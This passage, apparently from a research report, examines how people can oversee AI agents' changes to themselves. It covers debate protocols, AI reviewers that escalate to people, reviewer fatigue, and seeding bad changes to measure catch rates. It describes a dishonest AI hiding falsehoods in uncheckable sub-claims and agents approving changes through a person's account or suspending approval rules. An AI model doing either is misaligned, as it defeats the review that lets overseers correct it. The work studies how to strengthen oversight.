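People disagree with one another too, so another theorem treats each human answer as a probability. It assumes that if every such probability is wrong by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer is wrong by at most K points. The number of human judgements then grows with K², regardless of the argument's length. With K equal to 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million human answers about the disputed step. Proofs like this often use much larger constants than necessary, and the computer-checked version uses different ones. Still, the theorem gives no reason to think that 100 reviews a week would be enough.

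Writing out every step is also a lot of work. For a code change, the first AI would have to document how and why every piece works. It would be easier to break a claim into smaller claims and expand only the one the critic disputes. But a dishonest AI can break an easy question into parts that nobody can check. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a large number is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take too long. A dishonest AI can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains no factor. The critic knows that at least one of the claims about ranges is false but can't tell which.

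In the 2025 protocol, the critic estimates how likely each claim is to be true, which is easier than finding the false claim. The first AI must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and neither AI knows which, the critic can give each a 90% chance of being true, and the first AI gains little by challenging any of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a critic with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest opponent can win on average. The extra power needed stays modest only if each round has few claims, because one factor in the bound is 2^(3q) for q claims, or about a billion for ten. An honest AI is sure to win only if it knows the answer to every smaller claim and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates have only a limited effect on the conclusion. The protocol may reject a correct argument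 that isn't stable. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

#### Is "this change is harmless" a stable claim?

Reviewers mostly want to know whether a change contains anything harmful, which is an awkward question for debate. A change is harmless only if all its parts are. If it has ten parts and each has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful can be as high as 10%. When small doubts add up like this, the protocol loses most of its advantage over checking every part. Overlapping evidence, such as several tests of the same behaviour, would help because the conclusion would no longer depend on any single test.

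A similar limit applies to an alternative to debate that uses only one AI. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able AIs, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They prove that a person can instead spot-check a single AI's work if the result would survive a few wrong answers. In their most efficient version, the number of human judgements is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the share of answers that could be wrong without affecting the result. The number of checks under the rule of three is also proportional to 1/ε. A literature review that counts hundreds of studies might tolerate a few mistakes, but a security review fails if it misses the one line that disables a scan. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no single-AI method can work for every calculation that depends on human judgement.

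### AI reviewers that ask for help

At OpenAI, an AI reviewer already examines every proposed code change, and Claude does much the same for the Claude Code team. If the AI reviewer passes only the hard cases to people, they judge only the changes that the AIs could not settle.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes an agent harness from Amazon that works this way and measures how often it would need a person. Actions that the harness can undo, or whose reach a person has limited in advance, need no review. For other actions, a second model reads the proposed action and the agent's reason for it, then labels the action safe or risky. The agent then decides whether to go ahead, find another way or give up. If it chooses to go ahead with an action labelled risky, it can defend the choice once. A person decides only if the agent and the second model still disagree.

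In the experiments, an agent using Claude Opus 5 attempted 37 programming tasks three times each, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. The reviewer examined every shell command, which made up a quarter of the agent's tool calls. It initially judged about two-thirds of the commands "safe", and about 90% ended with that verdict. The agent replaced about 6% with a safer alternative and withdrew another 2%. The remaining 2.4% ended in a disagreement for a person to settle.

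Review didn't measurably change how many tasks the agent solved, but it raised the number of model calls per attempt by roughly 85%. The reviewer was a cheaper model than the agent.

An even smaller share reaches people in an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI, in which the agent stopped to ask the user about 3 of 10,000 actions (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

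If 2.4% of self-modifications ended in disagreement, people would have 48 to settle each week in the running example and could use the other 52 reviews to check a random sample of the rest. But these figures measure how much work is left for people, not how safe the result is, since a reviewer that approved everything would leave them no work. No person took part in the L3M experiments, because the researchers fixed the answer to every disagreement in advance. They also don't report how many of the commands the reviewer called safe were actually safe.

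L3M also has a simpler way to make one judgement cover many changes. Several agents can start from the same instructions, and each can edit its own copy. Only a person can publish an edit to the shared version, and the other agents can then adopt it. If 50 agents have each learned that the database must be running before the tests, a person can approve the lesson once instead of reviewing 50 memories. A mistake in the shared version would spread just as widely, so an edit to it deserves a slower review than a single memory. Eisenach and colleagues report no measured gain from this arrangement yet.

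### When everyone misses the same mistakes

All these methods start from human judgement, which can become less reliable when an agent is trained on it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents that do safety research. It notes that when people train a system to win their approval, the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice, even if the agent has no intention of deceiving anyone.

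Suppose that 16 of the week's 20 bad changes are of kinds that reviewers always recognise, and four are of kinds they always miss. The team trains the agent on the reviewers' verdicts until it makes only two of the recognisable kind a week. It still makes the other four, because reviewers never rejected any of that kind. The agent now makes six bad changes a week instead of 20, but reviewers catch only 33% of them, down from 80%. A team that still assumed a catch rate of 80% would estimate from the two it caught that the agent had made 2.5 bad changes, less than half the true number.

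Adding AI reviewers may not help much if they have the same blind spots as the agent. Suppose each AI reviewer misses 20% of bad changes. If two reviewers make independent mistakes, both miss only 4%, or on average 0.8 of the week's 20 bad changes. If they are copies of one model and miss the same changes, they still let four through. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make correlated errors because they share weights, training data and training methods. paddo's small comparison of reviews by two companies' models also suggests this. In the L3M experiments, the agent and the reviewer were different models, but Anthropic made both.

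Debate doesn't remove this problem. Bowkis and colleagues note that some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgements on which even experts disagree, and that existing methods can't satisfactorily combine uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason. The 2025 debate protocol partly addresses this, since the critic estimates how likely the claims in a round are to be true together, not just one by one. But this is also why the work it requires rises so steeply with the number of claims.

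#### How serious is the objection for self-modifications?

This objection is less serious for ordinary changes than for safety research. Bowkis and colleagues accept that in most fields, later work or real use eventually exposes the errors that reviewers missed, and people correct them. They worry that a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. If a bad memory slows an agent down, people can notice this in its later results and delete the memory. The objection applies fully to changes that break the low-stakes condition, because people may not get a chance to correct a mistake.

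Breaking a hard question into parts can also be worthwhile even if the breakdown is imperfect. As Bowkis and colleagues say, it helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole. A reviewer who can't tell whether a 600-line change is safe may still be able to tell whether it gives the agent access to a new folder.

Using reviewers from a different company, or automatic tests that don't rely on a language model's opinion, should make shared mistakes less common. People can measure the size of this effect. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts problems that only experts can check, then testing whether a method brings the non-experts closer to the right answers. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a body of research and another team look for them with AI help. Wang and colleagues' paired edits are a similar test for changes to a harness, and a team could give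 this test to any AI reviewer before relying on that reviewer.

There is still almost no direct evidence about self-modifications. The counterfactual loop is a proposal, and the results on debate are theorems, not experiments with agents that edit themselves. The figures from L3M and OpenAI cover agents' commands and other actions. Of these methods, only AI review has been tested on real self-modifications, by Wang and colleagues, and their test measured how well models detect tampering, not how well they choose which cases to pass to a person.

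## Does review quality fall as approvals pile up?

The running example assumes that reviewers always recognise 80% of the bad changes they read, no matter how long they have been reviewing. That may be too optimistic. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless changes might start approving new ones without really inspecting them, which engineers call rubber-stamping. The records would still show 100 changes reviewed a week, but the catch rate would fall.

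People approve more of agents' code as they gain months of experience reviewing it. It is not known whether they also miss more faults, because the research that tracked them could not measure the code's quality. There is better evidence that people miss more during a long session and when what they are looking for is rare. None of this evidence comes from people reviewing an agent's changes to itself.

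### Over months: reviewing agents' code on GitHub

Many open-source projects keep their code on the website GitHub, where an agent or a person proposes a change as a pull request. A reviewer can approve it, ask for changes, or leave a comment without a verdict. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents between January and July 2025. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews.

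The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. People approved 27.9% of pull requests in their first tenth of reviews and 42.4% in their last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%. The remaining reviews were comments without a verdict, and their share fell from about 61% to 52%, so most of the extra approvals replaced comments rather than requests for changes. But only 52% of people became more approving between the first and second half of their reviews, while 28% became less approving and the rest stayed the same.

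Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code. The average fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79, a drop of 22%. People whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while people whose rate hardly changed wrote as much as before. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers were inspecting the code less closely. But better code would also have led to fewer comments, because reviewers would have found fewer problems to write about.

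The median time between a pull request's opening and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of that time was probably spent in a queue, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading.

Approval rates rose for agents' pull requests but fell for those written by people in the same projects, for which the researchers collected 11,415 reviews. In January, reviewers approved 31% of agents' pull requests and 38% of people's. By June, they approved 29% of people's, about ten points below the rate for agents'. These figures compare whole groups, however. Only 26 people had reviewed enough of agents' work in both the early and late months for the researchers to measure how each person changed.

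The researchers also tried to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. But every reviewer's count goes up over time, and the median reviewer did only 17 reviews, so the data can't separate the two effects well.

#### Careless reviewers or better code?

Another possible explanation is that agents' code improved and reviewers were right to trust it more. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025.

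The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of people's experience to 36.8% in the second, which could mean that the pull requests improved or that reviewers missed more faults. Suppose reviewers read 100 pull requests, of which 70 have a fault. They catch every fault and approve the other 30. Some months later they approve 37 out of 100. Perhaps only 63 of the new pull requests have a fault, and the reviewers still catch them all. Or perhaps 70 still do, and the reviewers now miss seven of them, so their catch rate has fallen from 100% to 90%.

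Determining whether the reviewers changed or the agents improved would require a measure of code quality, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge they lack. Agents' pull requests stayed about the same size, but a 50-line change can be excellent or terrible. The comparison with human-written code doesn't settle the question either, since people had no reason to improve as fast as the agents did. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by nine or ten points for each of Copilot, Devin and Codex. The researchers read this as a change in the reviewers, but it could equally mean that all three agents got better.

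The cleanest test would be to compare the number of faults later found in the code each person approved early on with the number in the code they approved later. Until somebody does this, the study can't rule out the rival explanation, and both may well be partly true. The researchers favour what they call "reflexive habituation", but their main evidence is the drop in comments, which is weak support.

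#### A follow-up with mixed results

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, reexamined the same reviews and confirmed that approval rises, but they describe the effect as small. On average, a person's approval rate rose by 6.1 percentage points, about a quarter of the standard deviation of the changes across people.

They then examined the wording of 10,104 comments, on the theory that a careless reviewer would write vaguer ones. The comments did not become vaguer. Their average length was 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviewers' experience and 17.5 in the last, and there was no steady decline in technical detail, range of vocabulary or how often reviewers asked for something concrete. The two papers' findings on comments are compatible, because people left fewer comments but the ones they left were as detailed as before. The papers differ on human-written code, where approval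 fell in the first paper but showed no clear trend in the follow-up.

The follow-up did find that each person's late comments differed from their early ones by more than chance would explain. The shifts differed in direction from person to person, and some may only reflect a move to another part of the code. A program that used them to guess whether comments came from the first or second half of someone's reviews did only modestly better than chance, so it would be a poor way to spot a careless reviewer. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in wording, so comments probably wouldn't give an early warning.

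Both papers use the same seven months of data, so the second is a check on the first, not an independent replication. The data are also a poor match for heavy reviewing, since someone doing 100 reviews a week would pass the study's median of 17 on the first day.

### How much does an approval show?

Approval rates can mislead even when nobody's attention has changed. Coding agents often ask the user for permission before they run a command or edit a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. That sounds like rubber-stamping, but if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them, so they don't accept everything that appears on the screen. (They may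 reject a plan because they prefer a different one, of course, and not because it is dangerous.)

Many users stop looking at individual requests as they gain experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. The usage data are Anthropic's, and Resilient Cyber notes that the company describes the rise as a "steady accumulation of trust". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A system that learned from past approvals what to allow could then wrongly treat approvals given out of fatigue as consent.

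Even an alert user cannot judge some requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains if approved. Uninformative requests like this played a part in 31 of the 290 reports the paper examined, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval.

#### Pull requests that no person visibly reviewed

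*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that people often don't visibly review agents' code at all. Of 33,596 pull requests from agents, 61% had no recorded review and only 16% had any visible human involvement. People's pull requests may be neglected about as often. In projects with pull requests from both, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those by other people.

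The content of the comments differed more. About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, for example to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on pull requests by people. Counting every human comment as review therefore overestimates how much people evaluate agents' work.

#### Approvals under a person's name

A recorded approval may not come from a person, even when it carries a person's name. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this happened at Manji's own company, Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds software for lenders. The company was preparing for an audit of its security controls, and it required each change to the main code to have approval from someone other than the change's author. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 changes covered by the rule had such an approval. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was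 one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those cases, the change itself also carried signs that an agent had worked on it.

Manji does not claim that all 71 went unreviewed. Manji made some of the decisions, which an agent passed on, and left the others to the agent. Nobody recorded which were which, and GitHub displays both as ordinary approvals by the technical lead.

The other 192 approvals came through the accounts of two engineers, and they don't guarantee a close reading either. One of the engineers said that agents read the change, ran the tests and drafted the review, then the engineer checked their findings and decided. A person who checks only what the agents found may overlook what the agents missed. The same engineer approved two changes on condition that a specific fix be made, but GitHub doesn't support conditional approvals, and both changes were merged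 without the fix.

The 27% comes from one very small company, so it is no guide to what happens elsewhere. But anywhere that agents use people's accounts, an agent with access to its reviewer's account could approve changes to itself, and we could then learn nothing about the reviewer from the approval rate. Agents at Bashi AI could also suspend the approval rule, and before October they did so for individual changes.

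#### Careful about code, less careful about actions

People can review one kind of request carefully and another casually. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, perhaps because people who rely heavily on agents also hear more about what goes wrong.

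These habits are self-reported, and the researchers recruited their sample mostly through social media and an online survey panel. The distinction is still useful because an edit to an agent's memory or settings may appear to the user as a request to write a file rather than as a code change. A developer who would question the edit in a pull request might approve it without question as one more permission prompt.

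### Within a session: the fiftieth request

Anthropic's article on auto mode reports the most direct test of whether people miss more as approvals pile up. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

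Unlike the GitHub studies, this experiment had a right answer, so better code can't explain the decline. But Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to insert the dangerous command, or how many testers had seen 50 requests by then. If the timing was not random, the late group may have been mostly people who click quickly. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing these requests with an automatic check. The decline within a session is therefore plausible but not certain. These weaknesses cast less doubt on the overall result, that six out of seven people approved a command they should have refused.

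scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports a similar pattern from 40,000 plays of an online game about approving commands. Players missed about a third of the threats, and more of them towards the end of a run. The players chose to take part and knew that threats were coming, so this is weak evidence about people at work.

Neither figure estimates how often reviewers would catch a bad self-modification. People answer a permission request in seconds, while a reviewer in the running example has 24 minutes per change.

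#### Eighty years of watching dials

Psychologists have studied lapses like these since the Second World War, when radar operators missed signals during long watches. In 1948, Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer took a double step and the watcher had to press a key. People missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the later ones. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and many laboratory studies have since found it.

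It is less clear how much tiredness matters in skilled work. In England, two specialists read each breast-screening X-ray. In a trial published in 2016, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had the second specialist read some batches in the opposite order from the first, so that the two would not be tired for the same cases. If tiredness caused many misses, the pairs should have found more cancers this way. Among about 1.2 million women, the change in order made no measurable difference.

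Reading an agent's changes is more like reading X-rays than watching a dial, because reviewers set their own pace and each item gives them something new to think about. Applying Mackworth's percentages to code review would therefore be unwise. However, reading forty near-identical memories in an afternoon may be closer to his dial-watching task.

### When the thing to find is rare

Rarity can cause people to miss things even when they aren't tired. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2005 with a simplified version of airport baggage screening, in which people looked for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. People who rarely find anything learn to stop searching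 sooner and to answer "nothing there" more readily.

In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found that radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. They slipped X-rays with known results into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where fewer than one case in 100 shows cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in those X-rays, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same X-rays in a test where half showed cancer.

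In a 2007 experiment, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let searchers correct their previous answer, and the effect largely disappeared. This suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses that people noticed a moment too late. Wolfe's group later found that the option to correct helps much less when the search is difficult. Reviewing code is usually difficult, so the effect could well persist there, but these experiments all used pictures.

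If it does carry over, the share of bad changes that reviewers catch depends on how a team selects changes for review. In the running example, 1% of changes are bad in a random sample, 7.5% in the high-risk group, and about 15% among those flagged by the invented alarm. By Wolfe's percentages, reviewers would recognise about 70% of the bad changes in the random sample and perhaps 84% of those that the alarm flagged. Targeted review would then have a somewhat larger advantage in finding bad changes than the earlier figures suggest.

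Random reviews would also underestimate the base rate. If the team assumed a catch rate of 80% and the real one was 70%, the estimate would be about an eighth too low. Pooling data from more weeks would not correct this.

The rarity of dangerous requests may also explain part of the decline in Anthropic's experiment. After 50 harmless requests, a tester is more tired but has also learnt to expect few dangerous ones. A rest would reduce the tiredness but wouldn't change that expectation.

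### Over years: does oversight erode skill?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who oversee agents lose the ability to judge the work. Unlike tiredness, this loss does not go away overnight.

The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. When a machine does most of a job, its operator gets little practice and loses track of what is going on. But the operator still has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most. Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse in several ways. An agent produces more plans, commands and code than anyone can follow, so its overseer takes shortcuts. People who learn a trade using agents may never acquire the skill. And if developers train the next model on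 the approvals of tired or unskilled overseers, the model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

The paper takes a position and supports it with other people's research. Some of that research found misplaced trust in AI output. Users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These findings are worrying for anyone who relies on human review, but they describe people's judgment at one moment and don't show that the same people used to judge better.

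Other studies in the paper do concern decline, mostly among people who use AI to do a task. One reports weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is very different from measuring whether a reviewer can find a fault. Developers have also described becoming less familiar with code they no longer write. Applying these findings to people who oversee AI is an inference, but a reasonable one, since the overseer of a coding agent also stops writing code.

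Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues measured lost skill more directly in a 2025 study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% afterwards. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so other changes at the clinics could be responsible for the drop.

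Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These reasons explain why the task is hard, but they don't rule out adaptation. Reviewing can also build skill, since a person who reads 100 of an agent's changes every week may learn where it tends to go wrong, particularly if somebody tells them which faults they missed. It is not known whether this gain would outweigh the skill lost by no longer doing the work.

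### Reviewers of an agent's changes to itself

In the closest cases, people already decide on an agent's changes to itself. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support agent for users of high-performance computers. The agent turns experts' corrections into changes to its own harness, and people have the final say on every change that reaches users. The system records which changes it accepted and rejected, but the paper is about making sure that changes help the agent and does not study the reviewers. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reconstructs the history of 3,159 skills in 856 code repositories and examines what changed, who wrote the revisions and how the revisions affected agents.

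The laboratory findings on long watches and rare targets are well established, and so is the rise in approvals among those 400 GitHub reviewers. People who spend 24 minutes reading each of an agent's changes to itself could plausibly also catch fewer problems as they approve more, but that is an inference from this other work, because no study found so far has tracked such reviewers over time.

A team should still allow for the possibility that review quality falls, because tired reviewers can make an agent look better than it is. Suppose an agent makes 20 bad changes every week, and the share that reviewers catch drops from 80% to 40%. They would then catch 8 a week instead of 16. A team that still assumed an 80% catch rate would estimate that the agent had made only 10 bad changes, and might conclude that it had improved.

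## How can reviewers be kept attentive and their accuracy measured?

When reviewers reject fewer changes, they may be tired or the agent may have improved. To tell which, a team needs to know what share of bad changes its reviewers recognise. The most direct way to measure this is to plant some bad changes in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, which is how airports test baggage screeners. In experiments, planting targets has also helped people find more of the real ones, though usually with more false alarms.

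Using a second reviewer is another way to estimate how much the first one missed, but the estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same problems. One company's data gives some support for limiting how fast reviewers read. Rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals are sensible ideas, but nobody seems to have tested them on people who review agents' work.

### How many reviews are too many?

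Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a person who approves or blocks an agent's actions. The reviewer's reliability r, the chance that they stop a dangerous action, depends on how many actions they have already reviewed, ℓ:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with capacity C catches everything in their first C reviews. Each further review lowers their reliability by two percentage points, to a floor of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches the floor after 65 reviews.

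Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which needed a person's approval or should have been blocked. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. A lower threshold lets fewer dangerous actions through unseen but tires the reviewer with more harmless ones. With a capacity of 25, the best threshold sends 64% of actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones get through. If the guard sends everything, 57% of the dangerous ones get through.

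Turan assumed the decline in reliability and acknowledges choosing its slope and floor without fitting them to data from real reviewers. The high percentages also reflect a deliberately difficult set of actions that the guard scored poorly. The model therefore shows that extra review can backfire if reviewers tire in this way, but it doesn't provide evidence that they do.

The result also depends on the order of the reviews. In the model, reviewing a harmless action hurts detection only if it comes before a dangerous one. Someone who approves live actions has to review them in the order they arrive, but people who review changes after they take effect can start with the riskiest. Adding more reviews at the end then can't reduce what they have already caught. But a random sample of low-risk changes would always come last, when reviewers are most tired, so it would make the agent look better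 than it is.

Shorter sessions avoid this problem. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who read all 100 of the week's changes in one sitting would have an average reliability of about 56%. Reading 20 changes a day would keep the reviewer within capacity all week, provided a night's rest restores their attention, which the model doesn't cover.

Some evidence supports breaks. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which airport screeners began to detect fewer prohibited items after ten minutes when the workload was high. The initial drop was only 2%, but the decline then got faster. The EU limits X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that period. This limit is for screeners, who look at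 a constant stream of images, and would make little sense for reviewers who spend 24 minutes on each change.

### Planting bad changes in the queue

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the software put it there. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image. The software typically adds fake images to 1% to 4% of bags and records how many each screener finds.

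A team could mix changes it already knows to be bad, called seeds, into the queue of an agent's changes. Reviewers would know that seeds exist but not which changes are seeds. Software outside the agent's control would have to keep every seed from taking effect, even if a reviewer approves it.

#### Do seeds help people find real faults?

Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which newly trained airport screeners examined five sets of bags, only the fourth of which contained many weapons. The screeners were better at finding weapons in that set and stayed better in the fifth. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier laboratory work that tried seven remedies for missing rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.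 Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help.

Reviewing planted cases (seeds) takes time that a team could spend on a second reviewer. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared these two uses of time at equal workload. Participants, mostly students, looked for targets in noisy images, 4% of which contained one. In one arrangement, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image and used the time saved to search images with planted targets, which raised the share of images containing a target to 44%. A reviewer then checked the results.

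People probably found more of the real targets with planting, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, in the experiment that imitated tumours. People did not get better at telling targets from the background. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in a clinic. Each of their experiments had only seven pairs of initial readers.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a similar pattern. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, but their ability to recognise one doesn't consistently change. Seeds probably work mainly by lowering how much evidence people demand.

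Seeds can still be worthwhile when they make reviewers reject more good changes. Suppose reviewers read 100 changes flagged by an alarm, 15 of them bad. With seeds, reviewers catch 80% of the bad changes instead of 70%, but wrongly reject 6% of the good ones instead of 2%. They catch 1.5 more bad changes and reject 3.4 more good ones. A second person can recheck the 17 or so rejected changes fairly quickly. In a random sample of 100 with one bad change, the same shift would catch only 0.1 more bad changes and reject about four more good ones.

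The type of seed matters too. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for two rare letters, and planting one mostly helped them find that letter. Seeds that all delete a security scan might therefore do little to help reviewers notice a memory that tells the agent to leave out failed attempts.

Feedback can also do harm. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when told after every item whether they were right, presumably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Reviewers of an agent's changes rarely get such prompt feedback, so rarity may affect them less than it affects people in many laboratory studies. A team that uses seeds could tell reviewers only how they did on the seeds.

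#### Measuring the catch rate

Suppose 10 of a team's 100 weekly reviews are seeds. After ten weeks, reviewers have caught 70 of 100 seeds, so their catch rate for seeds is 70%, with a plausible range of about 60% to 79%. One week's results are much less informative, since catching eight of ten seeds is consistent with any rate from 44% to 97%. But if the catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, reviewers would catch about four seeds a week instead of eight, and the team would notice within a few weeks.

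Suppose the other 900 reviews were a random sample in which reviewers found six bad changes, or 0.67%. Dividing by the catch rate of 0.7 gives a base rate of 0.95%, or about 19 bad changes a week. The estimate is still rough because it depends on only six detected changes.

This correction assumes that reviewers never reject a good change. If they do, the base rate is

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

where q is the share of real changes that reviewers reject, s is the catch rate and f is the share of good changes they wrongly reject. Even a small f matters when bad changes are rare. With a true base rate of 1%, a catch rate of 70% and an f of 0.5%, reviewers reject about 1.2% of changes. Dividing by 0.7 would give a base rate of 1.7%, while the full formula gives 1%. Measuring an f this small would take hundreds of changes known to be good, so it is easier to have somebody recheck every rejection.

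#### Do seeds resemble real bad changes?

If seeds are easier to spot than real bad changes, the measured catch rate will be too high. The best evidence on this comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, in which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected images of prohibited items, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the projected items also tended to find more of the real ones. But screeners overall found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for projected images.

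A catch rate from seeds is therefore more reliable for tracking change than for measuring absolute accuracy. Even then, the team has to keep replacing the seeds. Screeners' scores rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

Measuring individual reviewers takes many seeds. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener were enough for a first indication of who was doing better, but that decisions with consequences, such as retraining, required an average of 214. Three reviewers sharing ten seeds a week would take 30 weeks to see 100 each, so a small team should probably measure its reviewers as a group.

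Some fakes are obvious. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software put the weapon among loose items in a tray and 8% when it put the weapon in a bag.

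Context probably matters for an agent's changes too. A bad edit inserted into a real change should be harder to recognise as a seed than a bad change written from scratch. Wang and colleagues' test of AI auditors used this approach and paired the bad edits with harmless ones, which would also let a team measure false alarms. Old bad changes are another realistic source of seeds, but any that reviewers rejected have already been caught once. Changes that passed review and later caused trouble would make a harder and fairer test.

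Seeds also use up reviews. With ten seeds a week, reviewers read 90 real changes instead of 100, so their catch rate would have to rise from 70% to about 78% to catch as many real bad changes as before. Airports lose less time because the bag with the fake weapon needed screening anyway. Putting seeds inside real changes would also save some time, since a reviewer who has just read the doctored version can check the original more quickly.

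Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed seed could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may start working towards the measure instead of its purpose. A reviewer whose bonus depends on catching seeds has a reason to learn what seeds look like. Immediate feedback is also risky, because a reviewer who learns that a suspicious change isn't a seed may assume it is safe. The team should therefore record the reviewer's verdict before revealing whether the change was a seed.

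### Two reviewers for the same change

Seeded faults measure how well reviewers find faults that somebody thought to plant. If two reviewers read the same changes independently, a team can instead estimate the catch rate from real faults. This method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of a fish population by catching some fish, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

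Suppose one reviewer finds 12 bad changes and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. The first reviewer found 8 of the second's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. If 12 is 80% of the total, the total is 15. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and m is the number they both found. Together they found 14 different bad changes, so about one remains among the changes they read. The formula doesn't cover changes that neither of them read. It is also sensitive to the overlap, and if they had found only six in common, the estimate would be 20.

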